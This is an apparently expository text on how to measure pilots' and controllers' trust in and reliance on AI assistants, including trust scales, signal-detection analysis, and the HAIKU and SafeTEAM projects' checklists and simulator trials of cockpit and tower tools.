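The most widely used trust questionnaire in human factors research is a scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). People rate 12 statements about "the system" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five are negative, for instance that the system is deceptive, that it will do harm, or that the person is wary of it. The other seven are positive, for instance that it is reliable, that it has integrity, or that the person is familiar with it. Researchers commonly reverse the negative ratings, so that a 1 counts as a 7, then average all 12 to get a single score.

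Some of the statements don't suit a cockpit tool. Suppose a pilot considers the diversion adviser unreliable and gives it a 3 for reliability, dependability, security, confidence and trust. She doesn't think software that ranks airports is deceiving anyone, so she gives it a 1 for "deceptive" and a 1 for "underhanded". After reversal, each counts as 7. If she rates the remaining five statements at 4 or 5, her overall score can come out at 4.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. The statement about familiarity is also a problem, because pilots become more familiar with the tool on every run, whether or not its advice is good.

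In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues report that the original version of the survey skews answers towards positive ratings. A mean of 5 out of 7 may therefore indicate less trust than it seems to. Comparing two versions of a tool on the same scale is safer, provided the skew affects both equally.

It is also unclear how many things the scale measures. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single range. The DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory in the United States later re-analysed trust data using a model that splits the statements into two factors. If a pilot trusts the adviser's list of airports but is wary of its ranking, a single average would make the pilot appear indifferent. Reporting the positive and negative statements separately would show both attitudes.

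Different trust questionnaires don't necessarily measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compares the Jian scale, which its developers built from data, with a scale adapted to fit an existing theory of trust in automation. It finds that the two measure different constructs. If one trial finds that explanations raise trust and another finds that they don't, the reason could be that they used different questionnaires.

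Researchers often adapt the wording to their own tool. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) cautions that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily invalidate it. The diversion team could avoid this by keeping all 12 statements as written and adding a few questions of its own, such as whether the pilot would accept the adviser's next recommendation without opening the weather report.

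The timing of a trust rating also matters. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, they made a first choice, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and rated their trust. When the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the final outcome was bad. It also fell slightly further if the person's first choice had been right, although this effect was marginal.

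So people's ratings reflected more than the aid's reliability. If the diversion team stopped one run as soon as the pilot chose the wrong airport and let another continue until the aircraft ran off the runway, the same error would probably produce two different trust ratings. The team should end every run at the same point and ask about trust after each one, since a single rating at the end of the session could mostly reflect the last thing that happened.

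### Eurocontrol's index and what controllers made of it

Eurocontrol wanted a trust questionnaire that controllers could complete during a simulation campaign without much disruption. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Goillau, Kelly and colleagues, 2003) describes the result, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI), named after the Eurocontrol project that commissioned it. Goillau and colleagues decided against using the Jian scale, partly because of its emotional wording.

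Controllers rate their overall trust in the tool as a percentage before and after the day's runs. They also rate seven factors that may contribute to it: reliability, accuracy, understanding, robustness, familiarity, liking and faith. The faith question asks roughly whether the tool would cope with situations new to both it and the controller. Controllers also rate how much they trust colleagues, pilots and themselves, which can help researchers recognise when a tool gets a low rating because the whole simulation is going badly.

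Goillau and colleagues tried SATI with four controllers in November 2000 and with 20 more that December. The controllers could fill it in, but they objected to rating trust as a percentage. They said that they either trusted a tool or didn't, and that a trust level of 57% meant nothing to them, though their confidence in a particular situation did vary. In a follow-up questionnaire for the larger group, 78% agreed that they either trusted automation or did not, and the same share agreed that they had various degrees of confidence in it.

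If controllers think of trust this way, averages can mislead. A mean of 57% might come from 20 lukewarm controllers, or from 11 or 12 who would use the tool on live traffic and 8 or 9 who would refuse. Lukewarm controllers may need better training, while a split suggests that those who refuse have a specific objection, which they should be asked about. Showing every controller's rating avoids this ambiguity and is easy with 20 people.

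Just over half of the controllers agreed that there was a minimum level of trust for using automation, and they put the reliability it required between 99.95% and 100%. The failure rates they considered acceptable were "never" or one in 100,000 interactions. The psychologist Neville Moray, who commented on the work, wanted to ask how many failures the controllers had experienced recently. That would be a sensible check, since their answers may reflect professional principle more than what they do in practice. One controller pointed out that after an accident, a judge would ask why they had relied on a tool they didn't trust.

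The kind of failure affected trust more than the number of failures. Controllers said they could go on trusting a conflict detector that missed a complicated conflict, but would lose trust if it missed a single simple head-on one. Planting an obvious error in a trial therefore tests something different from planting a subtle one. An obvious error may damage trust more, but operators are more likely to catch it.

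A more serious weakness of SATI is that Goillau and colleagues could not compare its scores with controllers' behaviour, because the first simulation had too few participants and the second had technical problems. They therefore did not know whether a controller who scores 80 relies on a tool more than one who scores 40. Trust ratings in the second simulation were low, as one would expect with unreliable equipment, so the index does respond to experience. Goillau and colleagues proposed a revised version but had not tested it. They also warned that trust and confidence may be hard to distinguish in translation, since the French "confiance" could mean either.

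### What operators do with the advice

The simplest measure of reliance is whether the operator uses the tool at all, but it is easy to misread. In the larger SATI simulation, some controllers ignored a conflict detection tool because they thought it unreliable, and others because it didn't help them. Goillau and colleagues suggest also looking at what controllers enter into a tool and how quickly they respond to it.

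For a tool that gives advice, the basic measure is how often operators accept it when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the diversion company adds a fifth run with correct advice to its trial. Each of the 20 pilots now receives three right recommendations and one wrong one, and flies one run without the adviser. The results are:

| | Pilot accepts | Pilot rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
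| Recommendation is right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Pilots under-relied on the adviser by rejecting right advice in 6 of 60 cases, and over-relied on it by accepting wrong advice in 2 of 20, or 10% each. The company had set a limit beforehand of two acceptances of wrong advice, which the pilots met. They also accepted 90% of right advice, above the 80% the company required.

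Pilots who accept a recommendation may not be relying on it, because they might have chosen the same airport unaided. Runs without the adviser can show the difference. If unaided pilots chose the best airport in 15 of 20 runs, the adviser raised that rate from 75% to 90%. If one unaided pilot chose the trap airport, the wrong recommendation may have misled only one more pilot.

Researchers can measure reliance more directly by asking for a decision before showing the advice, as in the image recognition experiment. If a pilot then switches to the recommended airport, the advice has influenced the choice. But pilots tested this way have already done the comparison that the adviser is supposed to save them, so they are likely to be more critical of its advice than on an ordinary flight.

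Recording how pilots check a tool's advice gives information that acceptance alone does not. A pilot who accepts correct advice without opening the weather report gets the same result as one who reads the report carefully, but only the second would have been likely to catch an error. The simulator can log which pages a pilot opens, and an eye tracker can record whether the pilot looked at the time of the report. These records also help distinguish between two reasons for accepting wrong advice. A prompt to check might help a pilot who never looks at the newer report, while a pilot who reads it but underestimates the effect of standing water needs a better explanation.

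More checking is not always better. Goillau and colleagues cite experiments by Muir and Moray in which people watched an automated system less often the more reliable it was and the more they trusted it. They also cite Moray and Inagaki's argument that it would be rational never to monitor a perfectly reliable system. No real system is perfect, but a pilot with little fuel and several other tasks can't verify everything. The useful test is whether pilots check more when the advice is more likely to be wrong, such as in rapidly changing weather.

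The time to intervene matters most for tools that act unless someone stops them, like the tower tool that implements its suggested runway order after a short wait. Experimenters should start timing when the operator could first have noticed the error, a point they have to establish in advance. They should also count the operators who never intervene. If 18 pilots take 90 seconds on average and two do nothing, the average describes only the 18 who intervened. Ninety seconds may be excellent in cruise but far too long on final approach, so the team should report how many pilots acted in time.

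### Telling right advice from wrong

Signal detection theory combines the two acceptance rates into one number, called sensitivity or d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the pilot an impression of how sound it is, and that the pilot accepts those that seem sound enough. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but impressions vary, and some wrong ones look good. If the impressions of right and wrong recommendations follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations.

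The formula uses the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) is 0. Ninety per cent lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so z(0.90) is 1.28, and z(0.10) is −1.28. For the diversion trial:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.10) = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56

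A value of 0 would mean that pilots accepted wrong advice as often as right advice. The comparison below adds two invented groups with invented trust ratings:

| Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Mean trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots in the example | 54 of 60 | 2 of 20 | 2.56 | 5.2 |
| More trusting pilots | 57 of 60 | 12 of 20 | 1.39 | 6.1 |
| More sceptical pilots | 36 of 60 | 2 of 20 | 1.53 | 3.8 |

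Pilots in the second group follow most of their adviser's errors, even though a comparison based on trust alone would rank that adviser best. The sceptical pilots catch as many errors as the first group but reject 40% of the good advice. A trust rating can indicate how willing pilots are to accept advice in general, while d′ measures how well they can tell when to accept it, which is the concern of EASA's objective EXP-12 on explanations.

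Each pilot saw only one wrong recommendation, so the d′ of 2.56 describes the group, not any individual pilot. It is also imprecise because there were so few errors. If one more pilot had accepted the wrong advice, d′ would have been 2.32. If no pilot accepts it, d′ cannot be calculated because z(0) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each number of acceptances and 1 to each total, for every group in the comparison. If pilots accepted 54 of 60 correct recommendations and 0 of 20 wrong ones, the corrected d′ would be about 3.2.

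A high d′ also doesn't determine how cautious pilots should be, because that depends on the consequences of rejecting a recommendation. Suppose the adviser is right 99% of the time in service and pilots behave as they did in the trial. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would reject 9 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 right ones. Those 99 rejections do little harm if each adds only a minute of checking, but pilots should probably accept more readily if rejecting means flying to a more distant airport with a sick passenger.

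### The objection to raising trust

ECA and IFALPA object to regulators' focus on creating trust in AI. They argue that fostering trust "as a branding exercise" is inappropriate and would make the tools less effective and less safe. In their view, trust should come from transparency, thorough certification, training and an understanding of the tool, and pilots should challenge its output when necessary. They also want a tool to present options, each with a confidence level, and never a single fixed outcome.

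The associations have an interest in keeping decisions with pilots, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest. The more trusting pilots in the table above illustrate the problem the associations describe. A developer could make the first group like the second by giving the tool a friendlier voice and a more confident tone, and a trial that measured only trust would record an improvement.

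More trust would help the sceptical pilots in the table, who lose much of the benefit of a good tool. "Trust is critical", EASA's AI programme manager Guillaume Soudain said when EASA (2025) published its survey. The aim should be calibrated trust, which ECA and IFALPA themselves name as the goal. Reaching it sometimes means raising trust and sometimes lowering it, so a higher rating is evidence of success only if trust was too low to begin with.

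It is hard to tell from a seven-point scale whether pilots' trust matches an adviser's reliability, because nobody can say whether a 5 is too high for an adviser that is right three times out of four. One solution is to measure trust in the same units as reliability by asking pilots after the session, "Out of 100 recommendations like these, how many would you expect to be right?" The adviser was right in 60 of 80 cases, or 75%. If pilots answer 90 on average, they overestimate it by 15 percentage points. Asking separately about calm weather and storms would show whether they know where it tends to fail.

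### Trust in tools that people have only read about

EASA's survey measured attitudes to hypothetical uses of AI rather than trust in tools that respondents were using. It was open for three weeks until January 2024 and drew 231 valid responses from aviation professionals with a connection to AI. They read eight hypothetical cases and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. In its press release, EASA reported an average acceptance of 4.4, but according to Berlenga that figure is the mean of all three ratings (4.58 for comfort, 4.34 for acceptance and 4.28 for trust). EASA also reported that about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one case, but 171 of the 231 did so, which is 74%.

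The case closest to what these trials test is a go-around assistant. If a threshold is about to be exceeded during the approach, it sounds a warning and starts the go-around automatically, though the pilot can override it. Trust averaged 4.50 and acceptance 4.27. Opinions on acceptance were widely split, with 50% inclined to accept the assistant, 34% inclined to reject it and 16% without an opinion.

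None of these ratings can be judged too high or too low, because the assistant has no track record. The description omits how often it orders an unnecessary go-around or misses a necessary one, so respondents had to answer from their general view of AI, their employer or the regulator. Many were not pilots, and since participation was voluntary, the results may not represent the profession. A pilot who has flown ten approaches with a working assistant, two of them with false warnings, is rating its observed performance, even if the question is worded identically. That rating can change with experience, and researchers can compare it with what the pilot did.

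The written comments are more useful than the averages to someone planning a trial. Respondents who rejected the go-around assistant often wanted a human to oversee it and asked who would be accountable if it made a mistake. One argued that a pilot can sometimes sensibly continue an approach after exceeding a single limit, and predicted that an automatic system would lead to more go-arounds. Researchers can test that prediction by having pilots fly the same slightly fast but recoverable approach with and without the assistant and counting the go-arounds.

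## HAIKU: a human factors checklist applied to aviation assistants

From September 2022 to August 2025, the research project HAIKU developed digital assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports, and tested some of them with pilots and controllers in simulators. It also produced a long checklist that design teams can use to examine their own tools. The EU paid €5.8 million of the €8.2 million cost, according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* lists 15 partners, including technology suppliers and organisations that might use the tools.

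### Six use cases and their levels

Barry Kirwan of Eurocontrol presents the checklist in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* and gives an EASA level for four of the six use cases. The last column below shows each tool's maturity on NASA's scale, which runs from 1 for an early idea to 9 for a system ready for operation. A dash means Kirwan gives no rating.

| Use case | What the assistant is meant to do | EASA level | Maturity |
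|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Startle | Help a lone pilot recover after a sudden shock | – | 4–5 |
| 2. Diversion | Propose up to three alternative airports to a crew | 2A/2B | 4–5 |
| 3. City air traffic | Manage drones and air taxis under human oversight | 3A | 1–2 |
| 4. Control tower | Suggest the order in which aircraft use a runway | 2A | 5–6 |
| 5. Airport safety | Find safety problems in an airport's data | 1A/1B | 7 |
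| 6. Passenger health | Monitor the risk of infections spreading in a terminal | – | – |

The level of the diversion assistant, COMBI, is debatable. It proposes airports and the crew chooses one, which makes it Level 1B under EASA's rule. Kirwan rates it higher because the crew can question the proposals and change the priorities behind them, which he considers a degree of negotiation. The level matters because most of EASA's human factors objectives apply only at Level 2.

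The startle assistant, FOCUS, is also hard to classify. It draws boxes around instruments the pilot should look at, which alone would make it Level 1A. But its designers also want it to detect when the pilot is startled, switch itself on and take over monitoring the flight parameters, which is closer to Level 2.

Ratings changed even for the most mature tool. Kirwan rated the airport safety tool at Level 1A and maturity 8 in the preprint of *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, but at Level 1A/1B and maturity 7 in the article published three months later.

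### How the questions came about

Kirwan first limited the checklist to machine learning tools for specific tasks, leaving out large language models. He then reviewed seven decades of human factors research, starting with a 1951 list of what people and machines each do better, and considered what each line of research implied for AI. He turned those implications into questions, also drawing on EASA's guidance, SESAR's methods and the EU's AI Act. He then tried the questions out with design teams.

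One question on the checklist is whether there are enough displays without AI input for the operator to verify the system's true status. An AI tool's explanation only approximates the calculation behind its advice, and few pilots could check that calculation. Kirwan therefore concluded that pilots need information about the aircraft's condition that the AI has not processed, which led to the question.

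The questions fall into eight areas:

| Area | Questions | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Whether operators help identify hazards |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Whether the operator can reject a task |
| Sense-making | 44 | Whether the operator can see data the AI ignored |
| Communication | 21 | Whether operators know what the AI records about them |
| Teamworking | 11 | Whether enough skilled people remain to cope if the AI fails |
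| Errors and failures | 13 | Whether operators have seen the AI give wrong advice in training |
| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills and training needs |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

Kirwan gives the total as 165 requirements, although his figures for the areas add up to 167. He counts 51 in common with EASA's guidance. Many of the others concern matters that EASA's human factors chapter leaves out, such as staffing and pay. He calls his review "somewhat subjective" because he chose its themes from four decades of work in aviation, nuclear power and petrochemicals.

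Design requirements are usually instructions, but Kirwan preferred to write the checklist as questions because it is meant to help designers, not to certify tools. Nobody yet knows the best solution to many of the problems, and he expected questions to encourage more creative answers. The drawback is that a team can largely decide for itself what counts as a good answer.

### How a design team answers them

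In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) use an earlier version of the checklist, with 160 questions in nine areas, and describe who should take part in the review. A human factors specialist leads it, joined by the person responsible for the design, at least one AI developer, and at least one operator who has tried the tool in a simulator or as a mock-up.

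For each question, the team answers "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided" and writes down its reasons. If a requirement applies and the tool does not meet it, the team has to change the design. A review typically takes a full day. Answering all 165 questions in eight hours would leave less than three minutes for each, although the team can skip many of them early in a project.

The tool's maturity determines which questions the team can answer. At levels 1 and 2, the main issue is who will be in charge. At levels 3 and 4, the team has early prototypes and can walk through scenarios to find out what the operator would understand. At levels 5 and 6, realistic simulations also reveal errors and failures. Training and staffing mostly wait until levels 7 to 9, though Kirwan advises considering staffing early because it can make a project fail. He thinks levels 3 to 6 matter most because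 designers then decide how the operator and the tool will interact. Later, training may be the only way to make up for a poor design.

### Five pilots and a lightning strike

A loud bang or a flash can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. In an airliner today, the other pilot can help, but FOCUS is designed for a future cockpit with only one pilot. It is meant to calm the pilot and direct their attention.

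Two signals are meant to calm the pilot: a green light that brightens and dims in a ten-second cycle to guide breathing, and a wrist device that vibrates 60 times a minute like a slow heartbeat. FOCUS directs the pilot's attention by calculating a score for each flight parameter, such as speed or altitude. The score falls while the pilot is not looking at that parameter, at a rate that depends on how important the parameter is and how fast it is changing. A coloured box appears around the instrument when the score drops below a certain level, and a more urgent one follows if the score keeps falling. The box disappears when an eye tracker registers that the pilot has looked.

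In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues tested the assistant with five professional pilots, who each flew alone in an Airbus A320 simulator after about 20 minutes of training. All five experienced a lightning strike on final approach that disconnected the automatic systems. Three also flew a take-off in which cargo came loose and the nose pitched up sharply. The software could not yet detect startle, so the experimenters themselves switched on the assistant, using the Wizard of Oz technique.

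The lightning startled the pilots, as intended. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their startle at 7.0 and their surprise at 7.6 on average, compared with 3.7 and 5.0 for the loose cargo. They gave the attention guidance 3.85 out of 5 for usefulness, and one was glad it had pointed out a change in speed that he had missed.

The calming function did less well. No pilot noticed the vibration during the emergencies, although all had felt it in training. Several found it hard to think about breathing while dealing with the failed automation. The eye tracker also repeatedly failed to register when pilots looked at the heading or the runway alignment indicator, so red boxes stayed around those instruments and some pilots no longer knew where to look first.

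Duchevet and colleagues do not describe any flights without the assistant or any workload scale. They discussed trust in the final interview but report no trust score. Kirwan nevertheless writes that two simulations showed that FOCUS helped pilots quickly regain situation awareness and control. The five pilots in the first simulation felt that FOCUS helped them stay aware of the situation but were unsure whether it reduced the effects of startle. One thought he would have checked the right instruments anyway, but more slowly.

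### The same assistant on the checklist

In December 2023, shortly after trials with pilots, the FOCUS team spent a day on the checklist at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse. Kirwan has published a sample of the answers, including some later updates. He gives a joint verdict for the startle, diversion and tower tools, followed by reasons for each. The reasons below are for FOCUS, except in the last row, where they apply to all three tools.

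| Question, shortened | Joint verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the operator still in charge? | Yes | The pilot remains in control and can switch FOCUS off |
| Is the way of interacting suitable? | Yes / to be decided | Pilots liked the colour coding but found red too strong |
| Can the operator see the AI's picture of the situation? | Yes | A tablet beside the pilot summarises it |
| Can the operator change the AI's parameters? | No / to be decided | Not with FOCUS, because it is for emergencies |
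| Can the operator stay ahead of events, except for short periods? | Yes | The pilot can only react, but the period is short |
| Does the operator trust the AI without over-trusting it, and learn to recognise its errors? | Yes | Operators knew the tools were prototypes; nobody taught them to recognise errors |

The "yes" answer about the tablet means only that the information was available, and startled pilots did not benefit from it. The pilots said they didn't look at the tablet during the emergencies because they had no attention to spare. Kirwan acknowledges this in his reasons for other answers.

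The last question asks about both recognising errors and trust, and the two parts have different answers. The reasons given support "no" on recognising errors, but they do not support "yes" on trust, because Kirwan cites no measurement. He attributes the pilots' caution to their knowing that the tool was a prototype, so even if they were suitably cautious in the trial, they might be less so with a certified product.

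The review produced 27 issues for the FOCUS team to consider. Many requirements did not apply, and the team could not yet answer many of those on training and organisation. Several of the resulting refinements Kirwan lists are only topics for further thought, such as adapting FOCUS to individual pilots or preventing it from interfering with other alarms. The clearest change is that FOCUS now also calls out what to check, for example "vertical speed!". The team also worked on how the display shows whether the assistant is on, and decided to measure workload.

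Twelve pilots then flew with the revised assistant in a second round of tests. The analysis was still under way when Kirwan's article appeared in April 2025, so the article gives no scores and cannot show whether the spoken prompts helped or only added to the noise during an emergency.

### Results from the other use cases

Twelve pilots took part in simulations of COMBI, the diversion assistant. Kirwan writes that a crew needs 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport, whereas COMBI calculates its proposals in less than a minute. This comparison leaves out the time the crew needs to read the proposals, check them and choose one. He expects the tool to save at least ten minutes, which would leave two to five minutes for this. Whether that is enough depends on how often COMBI is wrong, and he gives no error rate.

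dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, describe an earlier stage of the same use case. They selected the EASA objectives that applied and worked them out in detail for COMBI. They were using exploratory simulations to compare ways of dividing the work between crew and assistant, and planned to test the final concept in a more realistic simulator. They report no pilot results.

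Controllers tried the tower tool in a simulator in Madrid, but Kirwan doesn't report how many took part or give any workload or trust scores. The controllers said they would probably use the tool when traffic was heavy, partly to avoid losing their own skills. This would make its effect on workload harder to assess, because a comparison in light traffic would test the tool when controllers might otherwise leave it off.

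Kirwan reports no tests with operators for the remaining three use cases. The city air traffic assistant was still an early concept, and he had not yet applied the checklist to it. But CORDIS records a first validation session for all six use cases by February 2024. By then the project had interface mock-ups for all six and low-fidelity prototypes for all but the diversion and city air traffic assistants.

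HAIKU also developed a validation framework, separate from the checklist, for testing the prototypes. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* describes it as covering success criteria, metrics and test protocols, and lists a plan and a results report for each of two validation rounds. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, names controlled experiments among the project's aims. The first FOCUS trial was useful for improving the design, but it was not a controlled experiment because it had no comparison condition.

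### What a review finds and what a simulation finds

The tower tool is the clearest example of what a team can discover without running a simulation. Alongside the checklist, Kirwan and colleagues drew a diagram of what the controller and the tool do at each step, then considered what could go wrong. In one scenario, the connection between the software and the controller's screen fails, so the runway order stops updating and the controller cannot tell that it is out of date. In another, aircraft from a flying school appear unannounced, and the controller has to fit them into the sequence by hand. In a third, a new controller takes over just as the order changes.

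A simulation with ordinary traffic might include none of these events, but once the team has thought of them, it can build them into a simulation and see whether controllers cope. The checklist also covers matters that a short simulation never could, such as whether there will be enough staff or how operators' jobs will change.

Simulations reveal problems that reviewers around a table would probably miss. A reviewer who tried the FOCUS wristband would feel it vibrate and could reasonably approve it, but pilots stopped noticing the vibration in simulated emergencies. Similarly, some participants in the first round of tests overlooked the arrows that the tower tool uses to mark a change in the runway order. Because the tool implements its suggestion if the controller does nothing, a controller who misses the arrows may also miss the chance to object. The review team still answered "yes" when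 asked whether the display makes the outcome of an alert clear, but noted that the arrows might need to stand out more.

Both methods can miss over-reliance. Kirwan reports that operators in all three simulations noticed when something was incorrect, usually because of an error in the tool's database. But he doesn't say how many errors there were, so readers can't calculate what share the operators caught. Suppose the database contained ten relevant errors and the pilots noticed four. In the debriefing they would describe those four, and the researchers could easily conclude that pilots notice errors. If the researchers had planted the errors, they would also have known about the other six.

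### When developers grade their own tool

The people who answer the checklist have good reason to want a favourable result, because the review team includes the person responsible for the design and at least one of the AI's developers. A "no" can mean more work for them, and answering "to be decided" postpones that work. The evaluation of the checklist has the same conflict of interest, because Kirwan developed the checklist, applied it within the project and reported that the design teams found it useful.

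Some of the published answers are generous. The three tools share a single answer, "yes", to the question of whether the AI can detect human errors and either report or correct them. But Kirwan writes only that the diversion and tower tools have the potential to do so, and for FOCUS he suggests that highlighting an instrument could count as error correction. "To be decided" would have been a safer answer for all three.

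As a precaution, the project has a human factors specialist lead each review and includes operators who have tried the tool. Pilots and controllers also joined the hazard studies for the startle, diversion and tower tools. According to CORDIS, the project built a network of around 100 outside experts and users. These people can raise objections that a developer would overlook, but the design team still has a say in the verdict. Some of the operators were also involved in developing the tools. The tower tool's product owner is a tower supervisor, and a test pilot from Thales, one of the companies developing the diversion assistant, worked with its design team.

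Written reasons are probably the most useful safeguard, because they let an outsider disagree with a verdict. A project could also have a second team, with no stake in the tool, answer the same 165 questions separately. Any questions on which the teams disagreed would be good candidates for a test with operators. The second review would matter more if a company wanted to use its answers as evidence for EASA's objectives, a purpose Kirwan did not design the checklist for.

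It is also unclear how much the checklist improved the tools, because Kirwan had no comparable team working without it. The FOCUS review came soon after simulator trials with pilots, so some of the 27 issues may have come from those trials. The idea of adding a voice seems to have started there, since Kirwan mentions it among the reactions to the first tests. The team could measure the checklist's contribution by listing every problem it knows about before the review and counting how many new ones the questions reveal.

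## SafeTEAM: an assistant that predicts unstable approaches

SafeTEAM, a European project that ran from 2022 to June 2025, tested an assistant that warns of unstable approaches. The simulator trial in Munich compared flights with and without the assistant, which HAIKU's first startle trial did not do. The project also asked aviation authorities to review this assistant and two others, one for air traffic controllers and one for planning drone flights.

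### What a stabilised approach is

On a stabilised approach, the aircraft settles into its final descent early enough that the crew needs only small corrections before landing. Crews check this at a set height, the stabilisation gate. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, leaves the exact limits to each airline. Beller and colleagues therefore set common limits for the trial, which applied from 1,000 feet above the airfield:

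| What the crew checks | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speed | At most 10 knots above or 5 knots below the reference landing speed |
| Path | On course for the runway, with only minor changes in heading and pitch |
| Descent | No faster than 1,000 feet per minute |
| Configuration | Wheels and flaps set for landing |
| Engines | Power suits the configuration and is not below the minimum |
| Crew tasks | Briefings and checklists complete |

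An approach outside any one of these limits is unstable, and the crew has to go around at once. Most of the limits come from the Flight Safety Foundation, but the foundation allows up to 20 knots above the reference speed and gives crews until 500 feet to stabilize the approach when they can fly by sight. A crew flying 15 knots above the reference speed would exceed the trial's speed limit but not the foundation's.

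Too much speed or height can carry an aircraft off the end of the runway, and too little can lead to a loss of control. The foundation studied 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing between 1984 and 1997, and found that unstable approaches were a causal factor in 66% of them.

### Why crews continue

A crew can arrive too fast because controllers offer a shortcut that leaves less distance to slow down, or ask the pilot to keep 170 knots until four nautical miles before the runway. One pilot in the trial said crews also delay setting the flaps to save fuel, which can leave them too fast at the gate.

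Those pressures explain how an approach becomes unstable, but not why the crew continues it. Beller and colleagues mention that a gust can briefly push the speed over the limit, and that many pilots continue because they consider the aircraft under control. One pilot pointed to his airline's operations manual, which allows crews to stabilise their speed later if air traffic control requires it. Another thought a late warning could itself tempt a crew into believing they can still make it. The trial had too few pilots to show how common each reason is.

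### What the assistant predicts and displays

The assistant grew out of an earlier design study, SafeTEAM's *Human Factors Design Principles for a Stabilised Approach Digital Assistant* (2023). It relies on a machine learning model trained on flight recordings of Airbus A320-family aircraft. The model uses data such as speed, height, weight, wind, flap setting and whether the autopilot is on. When the aircraft is four nautical miles from the runway, the model estimates how likely the approach is to be stable. A yellow "STABILIZE" message appears on the pilot's main display only if the estimate is too low. The message doesn't identify the problem or suggest a correction.

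When the warning comes four miles from the runway, an aircraft on a normal three-degree descent is about 1,300 feet above the runway and reaches the 1,000-foot gate a mile later. At a groundspeed of 150 knots, the pilot has only 24 seconds to notice the message, find the problem and correct it. A warning at six miles would leave more than a minute.

In its original tests on airline data, the model was correct in 85% of its warnings but caught only 53% of unstable approaches. Of the approaches without a warning, 97% were stable. These figures imply that about 6% of approaches in the test were unstable. In 1,000 approaches, the model would catch about 32 of the 60 unstable ones, miss 28 and give about 6 false warnings. When the model gives no warning, the risk of an unstable approach falls only from about 6% to 3%, so a pilot would be wrong to treat the lack of a warning as an all-clear.

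The model did worse in the simulator, which reproduces a Dornier 728, a smaller jet with a lower approach speed. Before the trial, the team had the simulator's autopilot refly 88 unstable approaches recorded by an airline that had not supplied training data. The model identified 21 of them, or 24%. The change of airline, airport or aircraft could explain the drop. The team then added 8 knots to the speed signal to compensate for the slower aircraft, and set the assistant to warn when the model's estimated probability of a stable approach fell below 95%.

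### How the team designed the trial

CORDIS's *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation* describes the three-phase framework that SafeTEAM developed for people without a human factors background. Designers first study the operator's work through interviews and a step-by-step task analysis. They then apply principles for cooperation between people and automation. Finally, they answer questions meant to expose problems in that cooperation before development continues.

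The framework also includes measures of trust, workload, situation awareness and usability. For the Munich trial, human factors specialists and simulator experts chose the measures and developed the scenarios together. They left out measures of two-way teamwork because the pilot cannot reply to the assistant's messages.

Five pilots from three airlines took part. Beller and colleagues do not state their experience, which makes it hard to judge whether the results would apply to new first officers as well as veteran captains. Each session lasted about three hours, including a practice run. The pilot flew from one seat while a researcher in the other helped with settings. There were three kinds of approach to Munich Airport:

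| Approach | Situation |
|---|---|
| Standard | The aircraft starts in line with the runway, and air traffic control imposes no constraints |
| Base | Air traffic control requires 150 knots until four miles from the runway |
| Short | A shortcut brings the aircraft onto its final approach only about six miles from the runway |

Each kind of approach had two versions, one for each of the airport's parallel runways. Every pilot was to fly one version with the assistant and the other without it. A script randomized which version came with the assistant, the order of the approaches, and whether the pilot had the assistant in the first or second half of the session. This is a good design for a small trial because each pilot serves as their own comparison without flying exactly the same approach twice.

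The Base approaches gave the assistant little chance to help. The pilots' information sheet listed a final approach speed of 127 knots, so a pilot at 150 knots had to lose at least 13 knots to come within the limits. Air traffic control allowed the pilot to start slowing at four miles, where the model made its prediction. By then, a competent pilot would already know that speed was the problem.

The model ran during every approach, but pilots could see its warnings in only half of them. The experimenters did not plant any errors, so all false and missed warnings, like the correct ones, resulted from the model's own predictions.

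After each approach, pilots rated their workload on the unweighted NASA-TLX, answered three questions about situation awareness, and rated how stable the approach had been. At the end, they completed a usability questionnaire and an interview. The planned timetable also listed questionnaires on trust and acceptance, but the final questionnaire covered only usability. Beller and colleagues considered trust difficult to measure directly with so few pilots and so little exposure to the assistant. Instead, they compared the pilots' stability ratings with the model's predictions as a "precursor" to trust.

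That is a weak substitute. A pilot can agree with the model because both have detected the same excess speed, even if the pilot would never rely on the model. A pilot who relied on it too much would also agree with it, and that agreement would look like a good result in the trial.

### What the simulator recorded

Five pilots flying six approaches each would make 30, but the results cover 24. Of these, 16 were stable and 8 unstable. Seven of the unstable approaches were too fast, and the eighth strayed only from the correct descent path. The model's predictions compare with the outcomes as follows:

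| | Unstable | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted an unstable approach | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model predicted a stable approach | 7 | 15 | 22 |
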